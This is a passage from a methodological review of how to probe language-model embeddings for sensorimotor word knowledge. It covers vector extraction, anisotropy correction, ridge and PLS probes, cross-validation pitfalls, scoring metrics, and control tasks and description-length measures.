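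When the words after the target do matter, one remedy is to enter the sentence twice and take the vector from the second copy, since the model has by then processed the whole sentence once. Feng and colleagues describe this method, called echo embeddings, but they tested models with extra training that lets attention run in both directions. That training alone made the sensorimotor predictions worse, and in most cases a further stage of training only partly made up for it. Retraining also changes the model, so the results no longer describe the original.

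### Vectors in a narrow cone

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors x and y is their cosine,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In many contextual models, all vectors share a large common component, so they crowd into a narrow cone and even unrelated words have a high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy. Feng and colleagues measured it with randomly paired words. In BERT it grew from layer to layer and jumped in the last few, which may help explain why those layers do so badly when researchers compare vectors by closeness.

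The common component raises cosines more for some pairs than for others, because words differ in how much of it they have. This can change a correlation, whereas an equal rise for all pairs would not. Suppose each vector has three numbers, for the common component, taste and loudness, and that "lemon" is (3, 1, 0), "siren" is (3, 0, 1) and "vinegar" is (1, 1, 0). The cosine is 0.90 for "lemon" and "siren" but 0.89 for "lemon" and "vinegar", so "lemon" appears slightly closer to "siren" than to "vinegar".

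Centring corrects this by subtracting the average vector of the vocabulary from every word's vector. If that average is (3, 0, 0), the cosine between "lemon" and "siren" drops to 0, and the cosine between "lemon" and "vinegar" becomes 0.45. Schiekiera and colleagues centre separately for each model, layer and type of input, because the common component differs between them.

Whitening centres the vectors and then multiplies each one by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. This gives every direction the same variance, so a few directions can no longer dominate the cosine, but it also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. When there are fewer words than dimensions, as with BERT and the Binder words, Σ has no inverse, so researchers must first reduce the number of dimensions or regularize Σ.

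A linear probe doesn't need centring, because subtracting the average μ only changes the constant: w·(x − μ) + b = w·x + (b − w·μ). Feng and colleagues' results fit this, since their most anisotropic Llama variant was among the best in most of their probing tasks. Centring and whitening therefore matter mainly for RSA and other comparisons of distances.

### How a poor choice can look like missing knowledge

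Henlein and Mehler tested whether language models associate objects with rooms (a fridge with a kitchen, for example), parts with wholes, and objects with actions. Cosine similarities recovered much less of these associations than classifiers trained on vectors from the same models. A researcher who had used only cosines might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge. Control tasks would show how much of the classifiers' advantage came from their own training.

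The choice of word piece can distort a comparison between models in the same way. In Turton and colleagues' results, BERT leads GPT-2 by 0.056 when both use the last piece and by 0.137 when both use the first. Someone who saw only the second figure could easily attribute the whole gap to GPT-2's weaker knowledge of word meaning.

### A default recipe

For a study that predicts ratings of single words, these choices are a reasonable start:

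1. Sample about 50 sentences per word from general web text. For ambiguous words, keep the sentences with the meaning that raters most likely had in mind, without consulting the ratings.
2. Run the model on each sentence and save the vectors from every layer at the word's own position, leaving out CLS and other special tokens.
3. Average the word's pieces, or take the last piece in a left-to-right model, and then average over sentences.
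4. Choose the layer, or a range of layers to average, using only the words on which the probe trains. Choosing it by the score on the test words inflates that score.
5. Centre the vectors before computing any cosine, with the average taken from the training words if the study also has test words.

Researchers should report the score at every layer, the number of words that split into pieces, and the number with too few sentences. They should also report scores for the question template and for a static embedding with the same probe. In Turton and colleagues' study, the best static embedding already reached 0.646, compared with 0.679 for the larger BERT with random sentences. Researchers can also divide each word's sentences into two halves and repeat the analysis on each. If the two halves' scores differ by as much as the models' scores do, the sample of sentences is too small to rank the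 models.

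## Training the probe and scoring it

Once every word has a type vector and a rating, a researcher can fit a probe on some of the words and test how well it predicts the ratings of the rest. Fitting the probe is routine, but choosing the test words and the score takes more care, because a probe can do well on a commonly used score without distinguishing one word from another.

### From a vector to ratings

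A plain weighted sum can overfit the smaller datasets. The Binder dataset, for example, has fewer words than a BERT vector has numbers, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training ratings exactly. This would be true even if the ratings were random. Researchers therefore regularize the probe by restricting its weights so that it can't fit every quirk of the training words.

Both Tikhomirova and Wulff and Chen and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses w and b to minimize

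Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

where xᵢ is the vector of word i, yᵢ is its rating and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If X is the matrix of centred training vectors, with one row per word, and y is the list of centred ratings, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The penalty affects some directions in the embedding more than others. Along a direction where the squared positions of the training words add up to d², ridge regression keeps a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of the weight that ordinary least squares would give. This fraction is 90 percent when d² is nine times λ and 10 percent when d² is a ninth of λ. A ridge probe therefore relies on the directions in which the vectors vary most and may miss a sensory property that shows up only in a direction where they vary little.

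The right λ also depends on the length of the vectors. If every vector were ten times longer, λ would have to be a hundred times larger to give the same predictions. Penalties from different studies are therefore not comparable. A fixed search range, such as Tikhomirova and Wulff's 1,000 to 10,000, can also suit one layer better than another unless the researcher first puts the vectors on a common scale.

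Partial least squares, the method of Chersoni and colleagues, first reduces each vector to a few numbers. Let Y be the table of centred ratings, with one column per feature. The method finds a direction u in the embeddings and a weighting c of the features, both of length 1, for which Xu and Yc have the largest possible covariance. The values t₁ = Xu form the first component. It then subtracts from X everything that t₁ accounts for and repeats the search until it has k components. The predicted ratings are

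Ŷ = t₁q₁ᵀ + t₂q₂ᵀ + … + tₖqₖᵀ

where each q lists how strongly the features depend on that component. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the numbers in the original vector, and a small k restricts it much as a large λ does. Chersoni and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 100 and settled on 30. All 65 Binder features share these components, so the method can use smell ratings to help it find the directions that matter for taste. A ridge probe for taste uses only the taste ratings.

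A network with one hidden layer can also capture nonlinear relations, such as a rating that is high only when two properties occur together. It computes

ŷ = V·g(Wx + a) + b

where W and V are matrices of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and g is a simple nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit. Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, used 150 hidden units with g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Gupta and colleagues used 64 or 128 units with g(z) = max(0, z). Utsumi's network had about 55,000 adjustable numbers, while its training data contained 34,710 ratings (534 words times 65 features), so it had ample room to overfit.

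Networks have scored modestly higher than linear probes. Averaged across the Binder features, the correlation for Utsumi's best embeddings was 0.634 using the network and 0.598 using a linear map, and the network scored higher for five of the six sets of embeddings. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, compared probes on ratings of emotion instead of sensation. For the strongest of their twelve models, R² on a list of some 55,000 words and phrases was 0.637 with a linear probe and 0.677 with a network. A linear probe is a sensible first choice because it scores nearly as high as a network and leaves less doubt about how much of the score comes from the probe's own learning.

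### Testing on unseen words

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the words into k groups, trains on all but one group, predicts the ratings of the remaining group, and repeats this until every word has a prediction. The researcher must also choose λ or the number of components without using the test words. Nested cross-validation does this by splitting the training words again. Chen and colleagues chose their penalty this way within each of ten folds. Chersoni and colleagues chose the number of components on a random split of the same words they tested later. This probably gave them only a slight advantage, because any number between 30 and 50 worked about equally well.

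With few words, it is tempting to hold out one at a time, as both Utsumi and Chersoni and colleagues did. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe a trap in this method. If N words have an average rating μ, the average without word j is

μ₋ⱼ = (Nμ − yⱼ)/(N − 1)

Holding out "lemon" slightly lowers the average taste rating of the remaining words, and holding out "carpet" slightly raises it. A probe that has learned nothing and predicts the training average will therefore give "lemon" a lower taste rating than "carpet". Over all words, its predictions have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true ratings.

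Real models also predict values closer to the training average when the data contain little useful information. In Austin and colleagues' simulations, a regularized classifier scored an average of 0.23 on random data, where a fair test gives 0.5. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Stronger regularization pulls predictions closer to the average, so leave-one-out testing also favours penalties that are too weak.

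Leave-one-out distorts the correlation much more than R². With 534 words, a probe that predicts the training average has a correlation of −1, but its R² is −0.004, which is close enough to zero. Chersoni and colleagues' results contain no obvious sign of the problem, since random vectors gave a correlation of −0.01, probably because the probe's 30 components overfitted those vectors instead of falling back on the average. Still, ten folds with similar average ratings are safer than leave-one-out, and computing the correlation within each fold avoids comparing predictions based on different training averages.

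### Keeping relatives together

A random split can put "walk" in the training set and "walking" in the test set. Their vectors and ratings are similar, so the probe can score well on "walking" by predicting ratings close to those it learned for "walk". Ciani and colleagues give "pleasure", "pleasures" and "pleasurable" as an example of the same problem in their own word list.

The usual remedy is to keep each word family on one side of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) groups words by lemma, the dictionary form, so that "leg" and "legs" stay together. It uses pairs of related words and drops any pair with one word on each side. The same rule would suit two-word entries in the Lancaster norms, such as "bus stop". An alternative is to group words by stem, which is found by mechanically stripping endings. This joins "pleasure" and "pleasurable", which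 have different lemmas, but misses irregular forms such as "go" and "went". Using both methods catches more related forms than either does alone.

Ciani and colleagues also tried a stricter split by meaning. They linked words that are close in WordNet, a database of word senses, found clusters in that network, and kept each cluster within a single fold. They chose the allocation that best balanced the folds' sizes and average ratings. This balancing should also reduce the bias that Austin and colleagues describe.

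Scores were only slightly lower with the stricter split than with grouping by stem. On a list of almost 6,000 words, R² fell by an average of 0.007 across the twelve models for linear probes and 0.014 for a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts a word's rating from the ratings of the training words closest to it. On the larger list, it fell by about 0.005 for both. Ciani and colleagues didn't compare either split with a purely random one, so their results don't measure how much pairs like "walk" and "walking" inflate a score.

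Whether to split the training and test words by meaning depends on the purpose of the probe. A researcher who wants to fill in missing ratings for a large vocabulary can train the probe on "lime" and test it on "lemon", because most new words will also be similar to words with known ratings. To show that embeddings have a general direction for taste, it is better to hold out all the fruits and test whether a probe trained on soups, cheeses and furniture still predicts high taste ratings for fruits.

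### What each score measures

Mean squared error is the average of (y − ŷ)² over the test words. It has the square of the rating scale's unit and depends on how much the ratings vary, so it means little by itself. Explained variance corrects for this:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the ratings)

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Chersoni and colleagues found a score of −0.73 for random vectors.

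A correlation across words takes one feature, such as taste, and compares the predicted ratings of all test words with the human ones. It ignores the scale of the predictions. If a probe gets every word in the right order but predicts only half the true spread around the right average, the correlation is 1 and R² is 0.75. The concordance coefficient, which Ciani and colleagues report, also penalizes errors of scale:

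ρ_c = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation, and the σs and μs are the standard deviations and averages of the true and predicted ratings. It would be 0.8 in the same example.

A correlation across features compares one word's predicted profile with its human profile over all the dimensions. Confusingly, Chersoni and colleagues call this measure, averaged over words, "word correlation". Their "feature correlation" is the correlation across words, averaged over features.

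Retrieval tests whether a predicted profile identifies its word. The researcher ranks all the human profiles by their cosine with the predicted one and counts how often the right word comes first, or among the first five or ten. In Chersoni and colleagues' study, the right word has a 1 in 534 chance of coming first at random. The score depends on the number of candidates, so a probe for the Lancaster norms, which have almost 40,000 words and many near-identical profiles, would score much lower even if it were just as good.

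### The average profile as a false success

Correlation across features has a serious weakness. English words in general have much more to do with sight than with taste, so a probe can get most profiles roughly right by predicting the same average profile for every word. The following table uses the average ratings that Lynott and colleagues give for groups of Lancaster words. The last column gives the correlation, over all eleven dimensions, between each group's profile and the average profile of the whole vocabulary.

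| Words | Vision | Head | Hearing | Hand/arm | Taste | Correlation with the average profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39,707 (the constant prediction) | 2.90 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.32 | |
| Strongest in vision (22,774) | 3.36 | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Strongest in head action (7,740) | 2.13 | 2.90 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Strongest in hearing (2,690) | 2.15 | 2.37 | 3.43 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
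| Strongest in taste (661) | 3.09 | 1.70 | 0.47 | 1.51 | 4.11 | 0.03 |

The first two groups make up 77 percent of the vocabulary. Individual words vary around their group's profile, so their correlations would be lower on average, but the constant prediction would still score fairly well. It gives every word a taste rating of 0.32, whether the word is "lemon" or "thunder". Across words, its R² is 0 and its correlation is undefined, because the predictions don't vary. In retrieval, it ranks the candidates in the same order every time, so it picks the right word exactly once.

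The two Mandarin words whose full profiles appear earlier also illustrate the problem. For "longing", the profile predicted by Chen and colleagues' probe correlates with the human profile at 0.96, but the average profile of the Mandarin norms correlates with that human profile at 0.76. For "breakfast", the correlations are 0.91 for the probe and −0.03 for the average profile. The "breakfast" result is much better evidence that the vector contains something specific to the word.

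Researchers can remove the advantage by subtracting each dimension's average from both the human and the predicted ratings before correlating them. Those who report the uncorrected score should give the average profile's score beside it. Random vectors are a weaker baseline. They scored 0.20 across features in Chersoni and colleagues' study, but their negative R² means the probe had added noise to the average profile, which would probably have scored higher by itself.

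### What the Binder studies found

Utsumi's 2018 study and the larger one by Chersoni and colleagues in 2021 set the pattern for this kind of work, though the models they tested are now old. Utsumi trained three kinds of static embeddings on two collections of text, Wikipedia and a corpus of American English. The best result, 0.634, came from the American corpus, although it was less than a third the size of Wikipedia. Chersoni and colleagues compared eight sets of static embeddings with BERT and ELMo, an earlier contextual model. Four of their results are enough to show how far the scores can disagree:

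| Embedding | R² | Correlation across words | Correlation across features | Right word first | Right word in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 30% | 76% |
| Best static (Word2Vec's method with grammatical contexts) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 23% | 74% |
| GloVe | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 18% | 58% |
| Random vectors | −0.73 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0% | 1% |

The static embeddings in the second row score higher than BERT on explained variance, the same on both correlations, and lower on retrieval, so any ranking of the two could be supported by reporting only one metric. The comparison also puts BERT at a disadvantage, because Chersoni and colleagues took its vectors from the last layer, which later work found predicts human ratings poorly.

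Both studies found that social and cognitive features were easier to predict than most sensory and motor ones. In Utsumi's best case, the correlations for the causal, social, cognitive and attention features generally exceeded 0.7. In Chersoni and colleagues' results, cognition, causation, social life and taste scored highest, while the other bodily senses, space and time were harder to predict. According to Chersoni and colleagues, Utsumi's 2020 follow-up study agreed with this pattern. Their explanation is that people learn abstract concepts largely through language but learn about concrete things partly through contact with them, which a text-only model lacks.

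The pattern fits a grounded or hybrid theory, but it is less tidy than the domain averages suggest. The visual domain has fifteen features, from "shape" to "dark", while taste and cognition have one each. Utsumi found that vision, pattern, shape, texture and sound were about as predictable as the abstract features. Emotional features did worse than social ones, even though people often write about feelings. Only some sensory qualities seem hard to recover from text, and the division into bodily and abstract features seems to only partly capture which ones.

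### How much SENSE explains of the Lancaster ratings

Gupta and colleagues used far more words. Their probe, SENSE, predicts all eleven Lancaster dimensions for the 34,110 entries that also have vectors in both Word2Vec and GloVe. They trained it on a random 70 percent of the entries, tuned it on 15 percent and tested it on the remaining 15 percent. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, they obtained these mean squared errors, averaged over the dimensions:

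| Method | BERT | Word2Vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Network | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

An error of 0.016 sounds tiny, but so does 0.028, which requires no knowledge of the word at all. The ratio of the two gives a rough share of explained variance:

R² ≈ 1 − 0.016/0.028 = 0.43

Because Gupta and colleagues round their errors to three decimals, the true R² could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.46. On the original scale of 0 to 5, the typical error falls from about 0.84 to 0.63 points. If the predictions are on the right scale, an R² of 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. This is a real signal, but it is well below the maximum correlations, above 0.9, that the reliability of the Lancaster norms allows.

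BERT's tie with the static embeddings is weak evidence that it encodes no more sensorimotor knowledge than they do, since Gupta and colleagues used the CLS vector of each word entered alone. They did this because they also wanted to test invented words, which have no natural sentences. But leaving out context and using the CLS vector both tend to lower scores, so better vectors from the same model would probably have explained more.

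With Word2Vec, copying the ratings of the five most similar training words worked slightly better than the network. Because the split was random, those five could include close relatives of the test word. For two-word phrases, Gupta and colleagues averaged the static vectors of the two words, so the vector for "bus stop" is similar to those for "bus" and "stop" by construction. The 43 percent therefore measures how well one can fill gaps in the norms, and it would presumably be lower for words with no relatives in the training set.

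### Whether text captures taste and smell best

SENSE's squared errors were low for taste and smell and highest for vision and hearing. Gupta and colleagues concluded from the low errors that word statistics capture taste and smell well, but the ratings for those two senses vary little, which could produce low errors by itself. To show how large this effect is, the next table lists the standard deviations in the Lancaster norms, converted to the 0–1 scale. Its last column contains the errors of an imaginary probe that explains exactly 43 percent of the variance for every sense.

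| Dimension | Standard deviation (0–5) | Error from guessing the average | Error with 43 percent explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Touch | 0.93 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Vision | 0.90 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| Interoception | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Taste | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Smell | 0.62 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

This imaginary probe is equally good at every sense, yet its errors are lowest for smell and taste. Always guessing the average smell rating gives an error of 0.015, which is lower than the trained network's average over all dimensions. The raw errors are therefore not evidence that text captures smell or taste especially well. SENSE's error was higher for vision than for touch, even though vision ratings vary less, so SENSE probably explained a smaller share of the variance for vision.

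Chen and colleagues report scores that don't depend on the variance in this way. They fitted ridge probes to static embeddings for 2,859 of their 3,000 Mandarin words. They avoided large language models so that training on images or on the published norms couldn't affect the result. Their rank correlations averaged 0.62 over the eleven dimensions, and all eleven were significantly above chance. Vision was highest at 0.78 and taste lowest at 0.39, with hearing near the top and smell near the bottom. But R² for taste and smell was comparatively high, which partly supports Gupta and colleagues.

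The two scores can differ this much when most words are barely related to a sense. Suppose that 10 words out of 100 are foods with taste ratings around 4 (standard deviation 0.5) and the other 90 have ratings around 0.3 (standard deviation 0.3). A probe predicts 4 for the foods and 0.3 for everything else, plus tiny random differences between words. Its R² is 0.92 because it captures the large difference between foods and other words. Its expected rank correlation is only 0.27 because it orders the words randomly within each group.

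Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty pulled weak predictions towards the average, which blurred the order of the words. This can't be the whole explanation, since pulling all predictions towards the average by the same factor lowers R² but leaves their order unchanged. The skewed ratings, which they also mention, seem a more likely cause. In their norms, only 70 of the 3,000 words have taste as their strongest dimension.

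Text-based vectors thus seem good at separating things people taste from things they don't. That would also fit taste's high position in the Binder results, although those too are rank correlations, computed on far fewer words. A correlation among food words alone would show whether the vectors also order foods by how strongly people taste them.

Chen and colleagues also compared whole profiles. They standardized each dimension, then computed the distance between every pair of words, once from the human ratings and once from the predicted ones. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.540. Standardizing removes the advantage of the average profile. But the predicted distances come from the trained probe's output, so the result doesn't show that the embeddings themselves are arranged by sensorimotor similarity.

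### Predictions for invented words

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether SENSE's predictions extend to nonsense words. A program generated pronounceable ones from English syllable patterns, and SENSE predicted their ratings from BERT's vectors. For each dimension, the researchers picked the 12 words with the highest predicted ratings. They excluded any that differed from a dictionary word by a single letter, shared a stem with one or sounded the same as one. For example, SENSE predicted the maximum hearing rating for "crilollering".

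The 281 participants, all undergraduates, then answered questions such as which three of seven nonsense words most relate to the sense of hearing. Three of the seven had high predicted ratings for that sense and four had high ratings for some other dimension, so guessing would find 42.9 percent of the intended words. The more often people chose a word, the higher its predicted rating tended to be, and the correlation was significant for 6 of the 11 dimensions:

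| Dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Interoception | 0.73 |
| Hearing | 0.69 |
| Torso | 0.57 |
| Vision | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Hand/arm | 0.43 |
| Smell, touch, foot/leg, head, mouth/throat | Not significant |

Each correlation is based on 28 words, and the one for hand and arm would not remain significant after a strict correction for eleven tests. The others are too strong to dismiss as chance, but they may reflect spelling more than sensorimotor knowledge. For example, "crilollering" passes the exclusion rules even though it shares its last eight letters with "hollering". BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces that also occur in real words, and the participants could have noticed such resemblances too.

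Gupta and colleagues tested whether short strings of letters had the same associations for people and for SENSE. The associations were similar for interoception, with a correlation of 0.63. One of the strings was "tion", an ending typical of abstract nouns, and abstract words often score high on interoception. For hearing, the correlation was 0.27 and not significant, so short strings of letters don't explain the agreement on hearing. Longer resemblances, such as the one to "hollering", still could.

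## Separating what the embedding holds from what the probe learns

A probe for taste learns from the word vectors and from the ratings it trains on, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves the identity of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could work as a lookup table, mapping the vector for "lemon" to the rating it was trained on, even if the vector encoded nothing about taste.

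Researchers developed the main remedies in studies of probes that predict grammatical labels such as noun and verb, where the same words occur many times in both the training and test text. A table of ratings lists each word once, which changes what some of the remedies can show.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task keeps the vectors but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang worked on part-of-speech tagging, where a probe receives the vector of a word in a sentence and chooses one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "lemon" drew "past-tense verb", it counted as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference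 between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for the first layer of ELMo show why accuracy alone can mislead:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the arbitrary ones, so most of its extra capacity went into memorizing. Dropout, a popular method that restrains a network by switching off random units during training, made little difference. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first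 layer, and that the probe exploits this.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They note that the ideal solution to a control task is a pure memorizer, which returns the stored tag for a known word and the most common tag for a new one. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. This objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe than against using it to interpret a score.

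Another objection is to the assumption that only the probe can learn arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets the tags by prompting the language model. It reached 74.48 percent on arbitrary tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. That difference would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A high score on arbitrary tags may therefore depend partly on the language model, not just on the probe.

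### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a blind guess among 45 tags takes about 5.5. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it.

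There are two ways to count this cost. The variational code charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures in bits how far training moved one from the other. The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

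L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(block i+1 | probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, because its predictions are already good in the early blocks.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a large network. Each cell gives the result for real tags and then for control tags:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousand bits) |
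|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At the input layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags than for the real ones. This makes sense because that layer's vectors identify the word but ignore its sentence, and only the real tags depend on the sentence. The code was still much longer for the arbitrary tags, since the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on this layer, and accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of them, but the code for those tags was never shorter.

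A codelength depends on the type of probe, the size of the dataset and, for the variational code, the choice of α, so it is not a property of the embedding alone. Voita and Titov answer that the two codes agreed and that their results hardly changed with the probe's settings. The method is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Voita and Titov define the codes for categories, but the online code is easy to adapt to ratings. Suppose the probe predicts a bell curve centred on ŷ, with a width that matches its typical error. Compared with always predicting the average, it then saves about

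½ log₂(variance of the ratings / mean squared error) = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits per word. An R² of 0.43, roughly what Gupta and colleagues' probe achieved on the Lancaster norms, saves 0.41 bits per rating. Adding up the savings over blocks of increasing size gives credit for fast learning. If two embeddings both end at an R² of 0.5, but one gets there with 500 training words and the other needs 10,000, the first gives the shorter code.

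### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues ask what it could mean for a vector to contain information about a label. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the vector R. A probe's errors make the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no reason to keep probes simple. On their view, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

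In the same framework, BERT's vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. BERT computes them from the sentence, and by the data-processing inequality, a computation can't add information about a label to its input. If no two sentences give identical vectors, no information is lost either, so the vectors and the sentence contain the same amount. This result is awkward for probing because a researcher can reach it without training a probe.

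The result is even starker for word ratings. If every word is given its own list of random numbers, the list identifies the word, and the word determines its average rating in the norms, so the list contains all the information needed to recover, say, the taste rating. Yet in Chersoni and colleagues' study, predictions from random vectors had a correlation of −0.01 with the ratings of new words. A useful definition of encoding therefore has to consider how easily a probe can extract a property from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues also reach this conclusion and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, though they don't propose a measure. Two candidates are description length and the score on new words after training on a fixed number of others, which most sensorimotor probing studies already report.

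The disagreement over simple and complex probes also matters less for ratings than it might seem, because a researcher who picks the probe that best predicts ratings for new words will often choose a simple one. A very flexible network would overfit the 535 Binder words.

Pimentel and colleagues do offer a useful baseline, which they call a control function. It replaces the contextual vector with a poorer one, such as the word's static embedding, and the gain is the difference in information:

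gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared multilingual BERT with fastText in eleven languages, measuring BERT's gain, or how much more information its embeddings give about a linguistic property. The gain was positive in only five languages for part-of-speech tags, and in all eleven for grammatical relations between words, though it was never more than 12 percent. In theory the gain can't be negative, so estimates such as −4.2 percent for Turkish tags show how much error comes from training on limited data. The equivalent test for sensorimotor ratings is to run the same probe on a static embedding, and BERT's advantage there has also been small.

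### Untrained encoders

A randomly initialized model has the same architecture as the trained one but hasn't learned anything from text. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained input vectors through an untrained version of its later layers. A linear probe tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly from the output, almost as many as from ELMo's trained second layer (96.6 percent). Selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4), so the probe seems to have relied more on recognizing words with the untrained layers.

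Voita and Titov made a similar comparison. In the first layer, accuracy was 97.8 percent with training and 95.7 percent without, but the online code took 192,000 bits with training and 294,000 without. The input layer alone took 462,000 bits. Even untrained layers shortened the code, because they mix in information about neighbouring words.

Both studies kept the trained input vectors, so comparisons with their baselines measure what training adds in the later layers. For sensorimotor ratings, such a baseline could score well because the input vectors already record which words are foods. Measuring the full contribution of training requires randomizing the input vectors too.

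Even a fully random model's vectors carry some information about a word when the type vectors are averages over sentences. At the position of "lemon", the model's layers mix in the random vectors of surrounding words, such as "juice" and "squeeze". Averaging over 50 sentences gives roughly a compressed count of the words that occur near "lemon", which is a crude static embedding. A moderate score for this baseline would therefore show how much of the signal is available from nearby words before the model has learned anything, and wouldn't suggest that the probe is faulty.

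### When every test word is new

Hewitt and Liang state that the highest score a probe can reach on a control task is the share of test items whose words also occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest. In running text that share is large. In a study of word ratings, each word, such as "lemon", is in either the training set or the test set, so the share is zero, and no probe can predict the arbitrary rating of a new word, however much it can memorize.

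This inflates selectivity. A lookup table with a million entries and a modest linear probe both score about zero on shuffled ratings, so the control task doesn't distinguish them. Overfitting can even raise selectivity if the score is R². Suppose one probe has an R² of 0.50 on real ratings and −0.01 on shuffled ones, and a badly overfitted probe has 0.42 and −0.30. The worse probe has the higher selectivity, 0.72 against 0.51. Tikhomirova and Wulff's selectivity, which subtracts R² on shuffled ratings, has this weakness whenever the test words are new.

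Dividing the errors instead of subtracting the scores doesn't solve the problem. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the target values ten times and reports

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

On words it wasn't trained on, the best a probe can do with shuffled ratings is predict the average rating. If it does so and error is measured as mean squared error, the control error equals the variance of the ratings, and the formula reduces to R².

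*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents selectivity as a standard check and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. When a probe is tested on ratings of words it was not trained on, high selectivity shows only that the probe predicted well. Testing on new words, rather than selectivity, protects against memorization.

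Arbitrary labels can still be informative in several situations:

- **Repeated words.** If a study keeps a separate vector for each sentence and splits the data by sentence, "lemon" can appear on both sides. Hewitt and Liang's control task then works as designed.
- **Leaks.** A researcher can shuffle the ratings among all words and rerun the entire analysis, including the choice of layer and penalty. If R² on the test words is reliably above zero, information about them has leaked into the training.
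- **Word families.** Giving each family one arbitrary rating, so that "walk" and "walking" share it, shows how much a probe could gain by copying from relatives across the split.
- **Categories.** Shuffling the real ratings only among foods, only among tools and so on preserves each category's average and destroys everything finer. The score that remains is what a probe can achieve by recognizing the category.

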